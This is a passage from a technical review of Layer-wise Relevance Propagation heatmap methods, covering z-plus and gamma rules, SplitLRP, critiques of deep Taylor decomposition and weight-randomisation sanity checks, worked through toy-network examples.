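where $N^+_{\text{final}}$ is the z-plus matrix for the same layer with all its weights negated. In the same two-class network, A then starts with relevance 1 at $g_1$ and −1 at $g_2$, and the heatmap is (0.09, −0.09). The signs are right, since A depends mostly on $x_1$. But every layer below the last still has a non-negative matrix and still reduces the contrast. Sixt and colleagues conclude that with more fully connected layers, the heatmaps would lose their class sensitivity again. A composite shares this weakness when its signed rules cover only the top of the network, though its signed part can extend over several layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also count it as an advantage that a composite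 marks evidence against the class in a single backward pass.

### Splitting the network into two streams

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, keep the negative contributions by rewriting the network itself. They express a trained ReLU network as a difference $f = g - h$ of two networks with non-negative weights only, using the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b .$$

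For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, one stream carries $a = 2$, the other carries $b = 1$, and their difference is the neuron's activation. The rewriting needs no retraining and leaves the predictions unchanged. The method, SplitLRP, runs epsilon-LRP through both streams at once. The streams lack the original network's cancellations, so their activations and gradients can become very large. SplitLRP shifts both streams together to limit this.

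The paper's abstract presents SplitLRP and a sister method, SplitCAM, as improving on the state of the art in every category of metric they used. In the results for VGG-16 that Zimmermann and Loho highlight, SplitLRP earns its place through robustness. Its heatmap changes by 0.282 under small changes to the input, against 0.519 for ordinary LRP with $\gamma = 0.25$. On their faithfulness metric, where lower is better, it scores 5.168 against 3.189, and it also localises objects slightly less well, with 0.588 against 0.615. (They computed the SplitLRP map at a late convolutional layer and the ordinary one at the input, so the comparison is loose.)

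SplitLRP also remains largely insensitive to the top of the network. Randomizing the weights of VGG-16's last three layers barely changed SplitLRP's ranking of the pixels (rank correlation of at least 0.999), although a measure of visual similarity fell to about 0.5. The researchers attribute the insensitivity to exploding gradients in the non-negative streams. The rank-one theorem suggests a related cause, because LRP-0 and z-plus are the same rule where all weights and activations are non-negative, so splitting the network can bring back the matrices that cause convergence.

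### Stability against class sensitivity

Several recent analyses treat the choice of $\beta$ or $\gamma$ as a trade between two goals. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, whose first author is Binder, calculates how large relevance values can get. For an alpha-beta rule with $\beta > 0$ in all $n$ layers, starting from a total relevance of 1, the distance between the upper and lower bounds is

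$$2^{n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1} .$$

For z-plus, the bound is 1 at any depth. With $\beta = 1$ and 16 layers, the formula gives about 3.2 billion. This is a loose worst case, but it shows how quickly negative shares allow relevance to grow. The bound does not depend on the size of the network's weights, whereas the corresponding bound for a gradient multiplies the weight norms of all layers. The paper presents this independence as robustness. It matters when averaging heatmaps over many altered copies of an image, because a smaller range means fewer copies are needed. The independence is not evidence of faithfulness, since a heatmap that gives every pixel the same share also stays within the tightest of these bounds.

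Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, measure both sides of the trade. For one image, they collect the heatmaps of all classes as the columns of a matrix, each divided by its sum, and compute the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which state how strongly it amplifies vectors in different directions. They define stability as $1/\sigma_1$ and sensitivity to the class as $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$, and multiply the two for a combined score. They also prove that a gamma layer can increase the total absolute relevance by at most the factor

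$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma},$$

where $c$ is the largest $c_k$ in the layer. For $c = 0.9$, the factor falls from 19 at $\gamma = 0$ to 5.5 at $\gamma = 0.3$. It equals $\alpha_k + \beta_k$ at the neuron with the most cancellation, so the stability comes directly from suppressing negative relevance.

Maess and colleagues, who include two of LRP's original developers, tested the gamma rule in the first three blocks of VGG-16. Heatmaps were sensitive to the class but noisy at $\gamma = 0.005$, and clean but much less sensitive at $\gamma = 0.3$. The combined score peaked at $\gamma = 0.04$ on both VGG-16 and a digit classifier with six convolutional layers. They write that when $\gamma$ is too high, the explanations can no longer distinguish between classes, which concedes the critics' point for gamma rules close to the z-plus rule.

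The combined score has a minimum of 1, reached when all heatmaps are multiples of one another. The best median score for LRP on ImageNet was 1.24, so about 65% of the matrix's squared size still lay in a single direction. Integrated gradients reached 1.26. Noise enlarges the singular values just as real differences between classes do, so a high sensitivity term shows that the heatmaps can differ, but not that they differ because of the classes.

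Tests that remove the most relevant pixels first and measure how far the score falls favour other settings. On ImageNet, Maess and colleagues found the best result at $\gamma = 0.3$, the value they use to illustrate low class sensitivity. The 2026 conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports that, over 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, faithfulness measured this way falls when $\beta$ is too high or $\gamma$ too low. For SwinV2-Tiny, an image transformer, it describes $\gamma = 10$ as too low and $\gamma = 1000$, which is effectively z-plus, as appropriate. These tests usually follow one class per image, so they reward a clean outline of the object and do not lower the score of a heatmap that would look the same for another class.

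The recommended values of $\gamma$ thus range from 0.04 to 1000, depending on the network and on what the researchers measured. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, 2023) addresses the problem that rule-based methods have many possible settings by searching for good ones empirically. Such a search cannot detect flaws that its metric misses, so it cannot replace a theory of which rule is correct.

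## Whether deep Taylor decomposition justifies the rules

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) is the Berlin group's explanation of why LRP's rules take the form they do. In *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017) write that the choice of rules had until then been mainly heuristic, and they derive rules from Taylor expansions. Later work cites the theory as a reason to trust the heatmaps. For example, a 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues, including Samek of the Berlin group, credits LRP with a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Sixt and Landgraf (2022) quote this passage in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* and argue that the theory permits almost any heatmap and that the rules violate its conditions.

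### Expanding the whole network

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a linear one, using its value and slopes at a chosen point. If the function $f$ is zero at that point, $\tilde x$, the expansion is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde x} (x_i - \tilde x_i) + \varepsilon ,$$

where the remainder $\varepsilon$ collects everything a linear function cannot capture. The point $\tilde x$ is the root point, and each term of the sum is the relevance of one input. A good root point lacks whatever made the score positive but otherwise stays close to the image. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, illustrate this with a photograph of a building whose root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out.

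In a ReLU network, the remainder is zero if the root point lies in the same linear region as the image $x$. Sixt and Landgraf define this region as all the points that can be reached from $x$ along a path on which the gradient doesn't change. Outside the region, the gradient at the root point may have little to do with the gradient at the image, and nothing limits the error.

Staying inside the region still leaves the heatmap almost completely open. In the small network from the first section, the logit of A is $7x_1 - 2.5x_2$ while both hidden neurons are active, and equals 2 at the input (1, 2). Each of these root points gives an exact expansion:

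| Root point | Heatmap for A |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (7, −5) |
| (0.71, 2) | (2, 0) |
| (0.86, 2.4) | (1, 1) |

The first root point lies on the edge of the region, where both hidden neurons reach zero. The first heatmap is gradient times input, the second is the z-plus heatmap, and the third is the uninformative even split. For any other heatmap $(r_1, r_2)$ that sums to 2, dividing each $r_i$ by the slope for that input and subtracting the result from $x_i$ gives the root point. The only limit is that the root point must stay in the region.

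The three heatmaps measure different things. The point (0.71, 2) differs from the input only in $x_1$, so $x_2$ cannot account for any of the difference in the logit. The z-plus heatmap is correct as a comparison with that point. It is misleading only if we read it as showing whether $x_2$ supports A.

Montavon and colleagues recognize that conservation alone rules out few heatmaps. They call a heatmap consistent if it conserves relevance and has no negative values, and they note that this includes heatmaps that spread relevance evenly over the pixels or put it all on the first one. They rely on the choice of root points to rule out such heatmaps.

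Their ban on negative values is itself a strong assumption. They explain that it treats the model as "devoid of contradictory evidence". That may suit a single-output network that detects one kind of object, but not a network in which evidence for one class counts against another.

### Search directions for a single neuron

In large networks the nearest root point often looks the same as the image, so Montavon and colleagues expand the relevance of one neuron at a time.

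Take an active neuron whose relevance equals its activation, $R = \max(0, \sum_i w_i x_i + b)$. Starting from $x$, we move against some search direction $v$ until the neuron's total input reaches zero:

$$\tilde x = x - t\,v, \qquad t = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i + b}{\sum_i w_i v_i} .$$

The neuron's slope with respect to input $i$ is $w_i$. (At the root point itself the ReLU has a kink and no slope, so the theory uses the slope from the active side.) The relevance of input $i$ is therefore

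$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - \tilde x_i) = \frac{w_i v_i}{\sum_j w_j v_j}\, R .$$

The rule now depends only on $v$. To get the z-plus rule, we set $v_i = x_i$ where the weight is positive and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere, which turns each $w_i v_i$ into $x_i w_i^+$. For the hidden neuron $h_1$, with weights 2 and −0.5 and activation 1 at the input (1, 2), four rules correspond to these choices:

| Rule | Search direction | Root point | Relevance of the inputs |
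|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (2, 2) | (0.33, 1.33) | (1.33, −0.33) |
| Z-plus | (1, 0) | (0.5, 2) | (1, 0) |
| $w^2$ | (2, −0.5) | (0.53, 2.12) | (0.94, 0.06) |

The $w^2$ rule uses the nearest root point, found by searching along the direction of the weights, and shares relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Montavon and colleagues recommend it for inputs that can take any value.

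The deep Taylor argument for z-plus starts from the fact that a neuron fed by ReLUs never receives negative inputs, so its root point should not have negative values either. The z-plus direction guarantees such a root point if the bias is zero or negative. Shrinking the inputs with positive weights to zero would leave only negative contributions, so the total must reach zero somewhere along the way.

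But this argument does not single out z-plus, because all four root points in the table are free of negative values, and the nearest of them is the one that the $w^2$ rule uses. Montavon and colleagues state in their 2015 preprint that the z-plus rule does not use the nearest root point. In *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016) call its direction "not necessarily optimal". They chose it because it gives a root point by a formula, whereas finding the nearest non-negative root point would require solving an optimisation problem. This is a sensible practical reason, but it does not show that the heatmap is faithful. Sixt and Landgraf accordingly object that the range of allowed inputs, which the 2017 paper uses to choose between rules, does not determine a rule.

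### From one neuron to a deep network

The derivation assumed that a neuron's relevance equals its activation. That holds for the hidden neurons of a network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of their activations. In a deep network, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it, and a Taylor expansion needs a formula for that dependence.

DTD supplies one by assumption. It writes the relevance of every neuron as its activation times a positive constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$. The relevance then behaves like a ReLU neuron with all its weights and its bias multiplied by $c_k$. This factor cancels from the ratio $w_i v_i / \sum_j w_j v_j$, so the single-neuron rule carries over unchanged. If we apply z-plus, the layer below gets

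$$R_j = a_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+}\, R_k .$$

Relevance has the same form one layer down, and the argument repeats until it reaches the first layer. The 2017 paper calls this the training-free relevance model. The model requires z-plus in every layer but the first, so the derivation does not cover the composite rules the group later recommended.

The proof that LRP-0 equals gradient times input has the same structure, but its coefficients are derivatives of the logit, which are constant within a linear region. Here $c_j$ contains activations and relevances that change with the input. In their 2016 summary, Montavon and colleagues call $c_j$ "approximately constant" because any one activation affects it only through sums over many neurons, which dilute the effect. The 2017 paper adds an argument for pooling layers, where the coefficient also contains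 a ratio of two measures of the pooled activations' total size. This ratio stays the same if all the activations grow by the same factor or if neurons swap activations, and in a large pool, independent changes roughly amount to swaps.

Montavon and colleagues also checked the approximation on pairs of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two layers of 400 detecting neurons to output 100 if one digit was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. They compared the training-free relevance model, which assumes a constant, with a trained one that predicts relevance from the activations below. Both put most of the relevance on the digit between 0 and 3, and their heatmaps were of similar quality. Expanding the whole network around a nearby root point left spurious relevance on the other digit.

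This is some evidence that the method works on a small detection task. The fault that critics later found could not show up here, because the network had only one output, so there was no other class to explain. The trained model was also not an independent standard, since both versions used z-plus in the top layer and the same non-negative pixel rule in the first layer.

### What a constant coefficient leaves out

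The assumption leads to an error in the two-class network, where z-plus ranks the inputs in the wrong order. The hidden neurons are $g_1 = 0.61x_1 + 0.39x_2$ and $g_2 = 0.52x_1 + 0.48x_2$, both equal to 1, and $B = -4g_1 + 5g_2$.

At the output, the z-plus direction lowers only $g_2$, from 1 to 0.8, where B reaches zero. The neuron $g_2$ therefore gets all the relevance, $5g_2 - 4g_1 = 1$. DTD writes this relevance as $c\,g_2$ and treats $c$ as a constant equal to 1. In the layer below, it then decomposes only $g_2$, which gives the heatmap (0.52, 0.48) and wrongly ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$.

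In fact the coefficient is $c = 5 - 4g_1/g_2$, which falls by 44% if $g_2$ falls by 10%. The full expression $5g_2 - 4g_1$ has slopes of 0.16 and 0.84 with respect to the two inputs. Both are positive, so expanding it along the z-plus direction leads to the origin and gives the correct heatmap, (0.16, 0.84). The wrong ranking in this network therefore came from treating $c$ as constant, which removed $g_1$ from the calculation, and not from the z-plus root points.

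The example is unfavourable to DTD because only one neuron supports B. In a wide layer, changing one activation would barely change $c$. But a search for a root point one layer down changes an input that feeds many of those activations, and their small effects on $c$ can add up. The assumption is safest where neurons receive little negative input and weakest where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, since a small change in either is then large relative to their sum.

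### Whether recursion allows more distant root points

Sixt and Landgraf's first proposition proves that the region in which a layer's root points are valid is never larger than the linear region of the part of the network above that layer. This contradicts the expectation that expanding one layer at a time would avoid root points too close to the image to be informative.

The proof works down from the output. The relevance at the output is the logit itself, so its root points must lie in the logit's linear region. Each lower layer expands a relevance that the layers above have already defined, so the limits on their root points also apply to it. Since the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, each region may be tiny, and so may the set of allowed root points.

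The proposition concerns the relevances of a whole layer together, but a single neuron's relevance can be linear over a larger area. If we apply LRP-0 at the output of the small network, $h_1$ gets the relevance $3h_1$ for class A, and the slopes of this relevance are the same wherever $h_1$ is active, whether or not $h_2$ is. Under z-plus, $h_1$ gets the whole logit, $3h_1 - h_2$, so the slopes change when $h_2$ switches off. A defender of DTD can avoid the restriction by treating the coefficient as constant, which makes the other neurons irrelevant. Sixt and Landgraf reply that no coefficient can be constant for all inputs, and that it could at best be constant within one linear region, which brings the restriction back.

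### Fixed and moving root points

The remaining freedom lies in how a root point changes when the input changes. Suppose we have expanded some quantity in terms of the activations $a$ of a layer, and its slope with respect to $a_k$ is $g_k$. The relevance of neuron $k$ is then

$$R_k(a) = g_k\,\big(a_k - \tilde a_k(a)\big),$$

where the root point $\tilde a$ may itself depend on $a$. To continue downwards, we need the slopes of this relevance. Within a linear region $g_k$ is constant, so

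$$\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_i} = g_k\left(\delta_{ik} - \frac{\partial \tilde a_k}{\partial a_i}\right),$$

where $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise.

If the root point stays fixed as the input moves within the region, the last term vanishes and the recursion reduces to the chain rule. Sixt and Landgraf's second proposition states that if the root point is locally constant in every layer, the heatmap is the network's gradient times the difference between the input and its root point, up to the relevance at the root point. If the root point is zero and the relevance there is also zero, the heatmap is gradient times input. The proposition extends the 2016 equivalence proofs from LRP-0 to all fixed root points.

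Sixt and Landgraf consider a fixed root point for each region valid and even desirable, since one would have to search for it only once. With fixed root points, DTD returns the gradient, and DTD was developed partly because gradients are noisy. The z-plus rule avoids this result because its root points change with the input.

For moving root points, the third proposition shows that the derivative $\partial \tilde a_k / \partial a_i$ enters the relevance of the layer below. DTD restricts where a root point lies but not how fast it moves, so this term can take any value. We can use it to change the heatmap for A in the small network without changing the relevances of the hidden neurons. Let the hidden layer's root point be

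$$\tilde h = \big(0.2 + s\,(h_2 - 1),\ \ 0.6 + 3s\,(h_2 - 1)\big).$$

The logit $3h_1 - h_2$ is zero at this point for every $s$. At the actual activations, $h_1 = h_2 = 1$, the root point is (0.2, 0.6) and the hidden relevances are 2.4 and −0.4 for every $s$. The value of $s$ affects only how fast the root point moves. In the layer below, we search for root points straight towards the origin, as in LRP-0.

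| $s$ | Slopes of $h_1$'s relevance with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Heatmap for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, −1.5) | (5.2, −3.2) |
| −0.5 | (4.5, 0) | (2.8, −0.8) |
| −1 | (3, 1.5) | (1.6, 0.4) |

All three heatmaps conserve relevance, and all their root points lie in the right linear region. The last heatmap wrongly presents $x_2$ as evidence for A. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that DTD can justify any explanation, and that such a theory is insufficient.

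The proposition shows that meeting DTD's conditions is no evidence in a heatmap's favour, because bad heatmaps can meet them too. It does not show that z-plus heatmaps are arbitrary, since nobody would choose $s = -1$ in practice. LRP's rules use a few simple search directions, and the training-free model ignores the movement of the root points by holding the coefficients constant. Sixt and Landgraf contrast DTD with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Four axioms determine that division uniquely, and DTD has no comparable set of axioms.

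### Biases and smooth activation functions

The 2017 paper requires all biases to be zero or negative and says that this guarantees a root point at the origin. Sixt and Landgraf give the counterexample $\max(0, 2x - 1)$, a neuron with a negative bias whose output and slope are both 0 at the origin. Expanding around the origin therefore predicts an output of 0 at $x = 1$, where the neuron outputs 1. The expansion fails because the origin lies in a different linear region from every input that activates the neuron. The valid root point is $x = 0.5$.

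The objection does not affect the derivation of z-plus for a single neuron. That derivation needs non-positive biases for another reason, to keep the root point from having negative values. But trained networks generally have positive biases too. If $h_1$ had a bias of 2, its activation would be 3, and the z-plus direction would lead to the root point (−0.5, 2), which no layer of ReLUs can produce. Montavon and colleagues say their framework does not allow positive biases. When they apply the method to two ImageNet networks, they treat each positive bias as an extra neuron that absorbs some relevance.

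Replacing the ReLU with a smooth activation function such as softplus removes the linear regions. Any point can then serve as a root point, but the expansion is no longer exact and may need many higher-order terms. The fourth proposition shows that the recursion also produces higher-order derivatives. Because the slope $g_k$ now varies from place to place, moving the root point changes $g_k$, and the next step of the recursion contains a second derivative. Each further layer raises the order by one, so a network with $n$ layers produces derivatives of order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave.

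### The root-point test

The training-free model does not guarantee that root points stay in the input's linear region, so Sixt and Landgraf measured how often they do. They built an untrained ReLU network with ten inputs, three layers of ten units, random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output exceeded 0.1, computed the root points that each rule implies, and compared the network's gradients at each root point and at the input. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so this check can overcount valid root points but not undercount them.

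For the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.70% of the root points passed. The other rules tested, LRP-0, $w^2$ and z-plus, also fell short of the 100% that the theory requires. Of the gamma rule's root points, 13.85% gave exactly the same network output as the input, so they cannot explain that output.

Sixt and Landgraf defend their use of an untrained network by arguing that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim. This is right if the claim is that DTD's root points always lie in the correct region. But Montavon and colleagues claimed only that the coefficients are approximately constant, which one counterexample does not refute. A network with ten units per layer is also a hard case for an argument that relies on averaging over many neurons. In addition, a root point fails the check if the gradient changes at all, so the 38.70% figure does not measure how large the resulting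 errors in relevance are. However, Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have far more linear regions.

How Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points may also have affected the result. Their text gives the formula derived above, with the neuron's total input in the numerator of $t$, but their pseudocode uses the neuron's relevance instead. The two agree only if relevance equals activation. For $h_1$ in the small network, which has activation 1 and a z-plus relevance of 2 for class A, the formula leads to (0.5, 2) and the pseudocode to (0, 2), which is well past the point where the neuron becomes inactive. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, some of the failures come from this step and not from DTD. A better test would measure the size of the errors in a trained network of realistic width. Their only experiment on a trained network, a model that answers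 questions about images, tested sensitivity to the class and not root points.

### Motivation or guarantee

The Berlin group does not appear to have published a direct reply to these arguments, but its earlier papers suggest one. In the 2016 summary, Montavon and colleagues describe a modest strategy of starting from a decomposition they regard as correct for a single neuron, then adding constraints and layers while trying to depart from it as little as possible. They also say it is an open question how best to measure a decomposition's quality.

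On this reading, DTD is a motivation and an approximation, and much of it still holds. It replaces a hand-picked setting, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, with one that follows from a stated root point. The resulting heatmaps are provably conservative and non-negative for one-layer networks. DTD also makes explicit which reference point a rule implies at each neuron, which helps in interpreting the relevance. For example, z-plus compares each neuron's input with one in which all the supporting inputs have shrunk and the opposing ones are unchanged, which explains why opposing inputs get no relevance.

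The stronger reading is that DTD gives users a reason to trust the heatmaps. The 2017 paper encourages this reading by criticising the earlier choice of rules for lacking "a strong theoretical justification", and Holzinger and colleagues state it explicitly. The arguments against it do not depend on the toy network. The single-neuron derivation fits LRP-0, gamma, z-plus and $w^2$ equally well, so it cannot show that one is more faithful than another. The extension to deep networks also rests on an approximation whose error nobody has bounded.

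The group's practical advice also goes beyond the theory. Its review *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends few fully connected layers, so that relevance stays connected to the concept being explained. This is in effect a warning about class-insensitivity, which the derivation of z-plus does not predict. Sixt and Landgraf also quote the group's 2019 overview of LRP, which advises users to inspect the network's layers and to ask the person receiving the explanation what kind is most understandable. That is a test of plausibility, which would be unnecessary if the theory settled which rule to use.

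### Attempts to choose better root points

If the root points are the problem, one response is to choose them more carefully. After finding that DTD's rules handle noise in the inputs badly, Kindermans and colleagues developed PatternAttribution (2018), which learns root points from data.

*Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) responds to the later criticism. It accepts that root points can lie outside the linear region and that DTD then fails to perform as expected. To fix this, it derives a relationship between ideal root points and the relevance that reaches a layer, uses gradient descent to learn a general procedure for finding root points, and constrains the final selection. The paper reports significantly better explanations for a range of image classifiers.

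Such constraints can rule out root points that are too far away, but alone they still leave too much freedom in choosing one, since the root point that gave the even split for class A was well inside the linear region. The optimisation therefore also needs a criterion for what makes a root point ideal, and the quality of the heatmaps depends on that criterion. Higher benchmark scores support the criterion only to the extent that the benchmarks measure faithfulness.

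## Whether randomising a network's weights is a fair test of a heatmap

We can test a heatmap without any theory of LRP's rules. We replace the weights in the network's upper layers with random numbers, which ruins its predictions, and see whether the heatmap changes. A heatmap that stays the same cannot have depended on the weights we replaced. Z-plus heatmaps barely change in this test. The Berlin group has replied that the test gives noisy heatmaps better scores, and that even a perfectly faithful heatmap would only partly change.

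### How the test works

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compute a heatmap on the trained network, randomise the top layer's weights, and compute the heatmap again for the same image and class. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left. On Inception v3, this cascade took 17 steps. In another version, they randomise a single layer and keep the others trained, to isolate how much the heatmap depends on that layer.

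The two-class network with hidden neurons $g_1 = 0.61x_1 + 0.39x_2$ and $g_2 = 0.52x_1 + 0.48x_2$, both equal to 1, shows what the test can detect. The trained output weights for class A are 5 and −4, and the table compares them with two sets of arbitrary weights. The LRP-0 heatmaps are correct because the network is linear here.

| Output weights | Logit | LRP-0 | Z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −4 (trained) | 1 | (0.97, 0.03) | (0.61, 0.39) |
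| −5, 6 | 1 | (0.07, 0.93) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| −3, 2 | −1 | (−0.79, −0.21) | (−0.52, −0.48) |

The z-plus rule gives $x_1$ between 52% and 61% of the relevance for any choice of output weights with at least one positive, even though the correct share can be almost anything.

Real heatmaps have thousands of pixels, so the comparison needs a similarity score. Adebayo and colleagues used several. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two heatmaps rank the pixels, and one can compute it with the signs of the relevances or on their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Sixt and colleagues also used when they switched the class, compares small patches at the same place in heatmaps $A$ and $B$:

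$$\frac{C_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2\,v_{AB}}{C_2 + v_A + v_B} .$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the means of the two patches, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are their variances, and $v_{AB}$ is their covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The left factor compares the patches' average brightness, and the right factor compares their patterns. Both factors are 1 for identical patches. The final score is an average over the image.

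### What the first experiments found

Plain gradients changed as soon as the top layers were randomised, and Adebayo and colleagues counted this as a pass. Guided backpropagation failed. On Inception v3, the results for gradient times input were mixed. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks were randomised, and both SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values remained high, but the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

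This result matters for LRP because LRP-0 equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. The study included only one LRP rule, epsilon-LRP, in an appendix experiment on handwritten digits. The small network from the first section shows how the split can arise. Reversing the signs of both output weights for class A turns the LRP-0 heatmap from (7, −5) into (−7, 5). The two heatmaps are opposites, but they become identical when the signs are removed.

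The outline survives because the image is a factor in the product. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying a fixed input by random vectors instead of gradients. The structure of the input dominated the result, especially for images with many zeros, such as digits on a black background. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion and also found that results for images do not carry over directly to text.

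Even a plain gradient can trace edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one random 3×3 filter and a ReLU, then adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neurons around it are active. That pattern, and therefore the gradient, is constant within a uniform region but changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the heatmap. A heatmap that outlines an object is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything about it.

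In a related test, they trained networks on images of digits and clothing with randomly permuted labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Gradient times input still showed the shape of the digit, though many attributions had changed sign. An analyst who looked only at the heatmap could have mistaken it for a real explanation.

### Results for LRP

Sixt and colleagues applied the cascade to a much wider range of LRP rules, on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They scaled every heatmap to the range 0 to 1 and used SSIM to compare it with the original network's heatmap.

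Under the z-plus rule, randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the whole heatmap. Random output weights can make the logit negative, and the rule then gives every input negative or zero relevance (last row of the table). After scaling to the range from 0 to 1, the trained heatmap (0.61, 0.39) becomes (1, 0), and the randomised one, (−0.52, −0.48), becomes (0, 1). The index would treat these as opposites, although the relevance has almost the same proportions in both. Sixt and colleagues corrected for this by also comparing the original with the inverted heatmap and reporting the higher score. This seems fair, because the sign shows only that the logit is negative, which is already clear from the network's output.

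With this correction, a group of methods including the z-plus rule and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ kept an SSIM close to 1 even after the cascade had reached the convolutional layers. The heatmaps from DeepLIFT and the gradient-based methods, including LRP-0, changed clearly. The methods fell into the same groups when the researchers switched the class, and again on ResNet-50. On VGG-16, randomisation did change the heatmaps from a composite with LRP-0 in its fully connected layers, but mostly by making regions brighter or darker.

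Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the code behind the 2018 results, which had kept guided backpropagation heatmaps identical as the early layers were randomised. Part of the original evidence against that method therefore came from the bug. In the corrected runs, its heatmaps still did not depend on the upper layers' weights.

Binder, Weber and colleagues in the Berlin group ran the cascade on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet images, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023). They also found that LRP and guided backpropagation did worse than gradient-based methods. But when they hid the image regions that each method ranked highest, LRP and guided backpropagation did better. They attributed the disagreement to flaws in the randomisation test.

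### Why noise gets the best score

Suppose a method ignores the network and returns random numbers. Its heatmaps before and after randomisation have nothing in common, so it passes with an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove a general version of this for SSIM. Consider all pairs of heatmaps with given patch means and variances and with a covariance that is not negative. The absolute value of the index is smallest when the covariance is zero, and that minimum is at most

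$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + v_A + v_B} .$$

The bound follows from the two factors of the index. The left factor is at most 1 in absolute value, because $2|m_A m_B| \le m_A^2 + m_B^2$. The right factor grows with $v_{AB}$, so over the allowed range it is smallest at $v_{AB} = 0$, where it equals the bound. With $C_2 = 0.0009$ and a variance of 0.01 in each patch, the bound is 0.043.

The 2018 paper already included a measurement consistent with this. To calibrate their scores, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient heatmaps for 50 images against pure noise and got an average SSIM of 0.00027.

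Using a different score does not remove the problem. The supplement by Binder and colleagues has matching proofs for rank correlation and mean squared error. If two heatmaps $A$ and $B$ are each scaled to have a mean square of 1, their mean squared difference is $2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[AB]$, which equals 2 if they are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2, as one would expect if shattered gradients make these heatmaps behave like noise.

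They also object to the scaling in the 2018 paper, which divided each heatmap by its largest absolute value. That maximum varies a lot from sample to sample and tends to grow with the number of pixels, so dividing by it adds variation unrelated to the weights. Dividing by the root mean square is steadier.

The noise argument is sound. A low similarity score can mean either that the heatmap changed with the network or that it was noisy from the start, so a method that scores 0.1 is not necessarily better than one that scores 0.4. But while noise can make a bad method pass the test, it cannot raise a good method's score to nearly 1, so the theorem does not explain the results for the z-plus rule.

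### What a partly random network has in common with the original

Binder and colleagues also defend methods that fail the test, arguing that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact and that a faithful heatmap should show this.

A network with randomised upper layers has the form $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ is the part with random weights. If $\phi$ does not respond to some input, neither does $f$, whatever $g$ is. A faithful heatmap gives such an input no relevance before or after randomisation, which raises the similarity score. For example, an unconnected input $x_3$ added to the small network has zero relevance for every choice of output weights.

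Binder and colleagues illustrate this on VGG-16 with photographs of a tench, a golf ball and a church. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, randomised the rest with five seeds, and made LRP heatmaps for the true class. The outline of the fish, the fingers holding it and the golf flag stood out before and after randomisation, while the lake, the grass and areas of skin stayed irrelevant. These areas also had little relevance when the researchers explained the summed activations of layer 12 directly, without the upper layers.

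The formal argument covers inputs that the lower layers do not respond to at all. The lake is a less clear case, because the lower layers may respond to it weakly and the upper layers could amplify that response. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because LRP produced all the heatmaps. If LRP's rules in the lower layers impose a fixed pattern, the lake would look irrelevant whether or not the randomised network responds to it. Blurring the lake and measuring the change in the randomised network's logit would be an independent check.

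Large activations give another reason to expect some similarity. Suppose a neuron receives a set of large activations $X_L$ and a set of small ones $X_S$, and every large one is at least $K$ times every small one. Its weights are random, with a mean of zero. Binder and colleagues bound the probability that the small activations together contribute more than the large ones. Given that the large ones' total contribution is positive, this probability is at most

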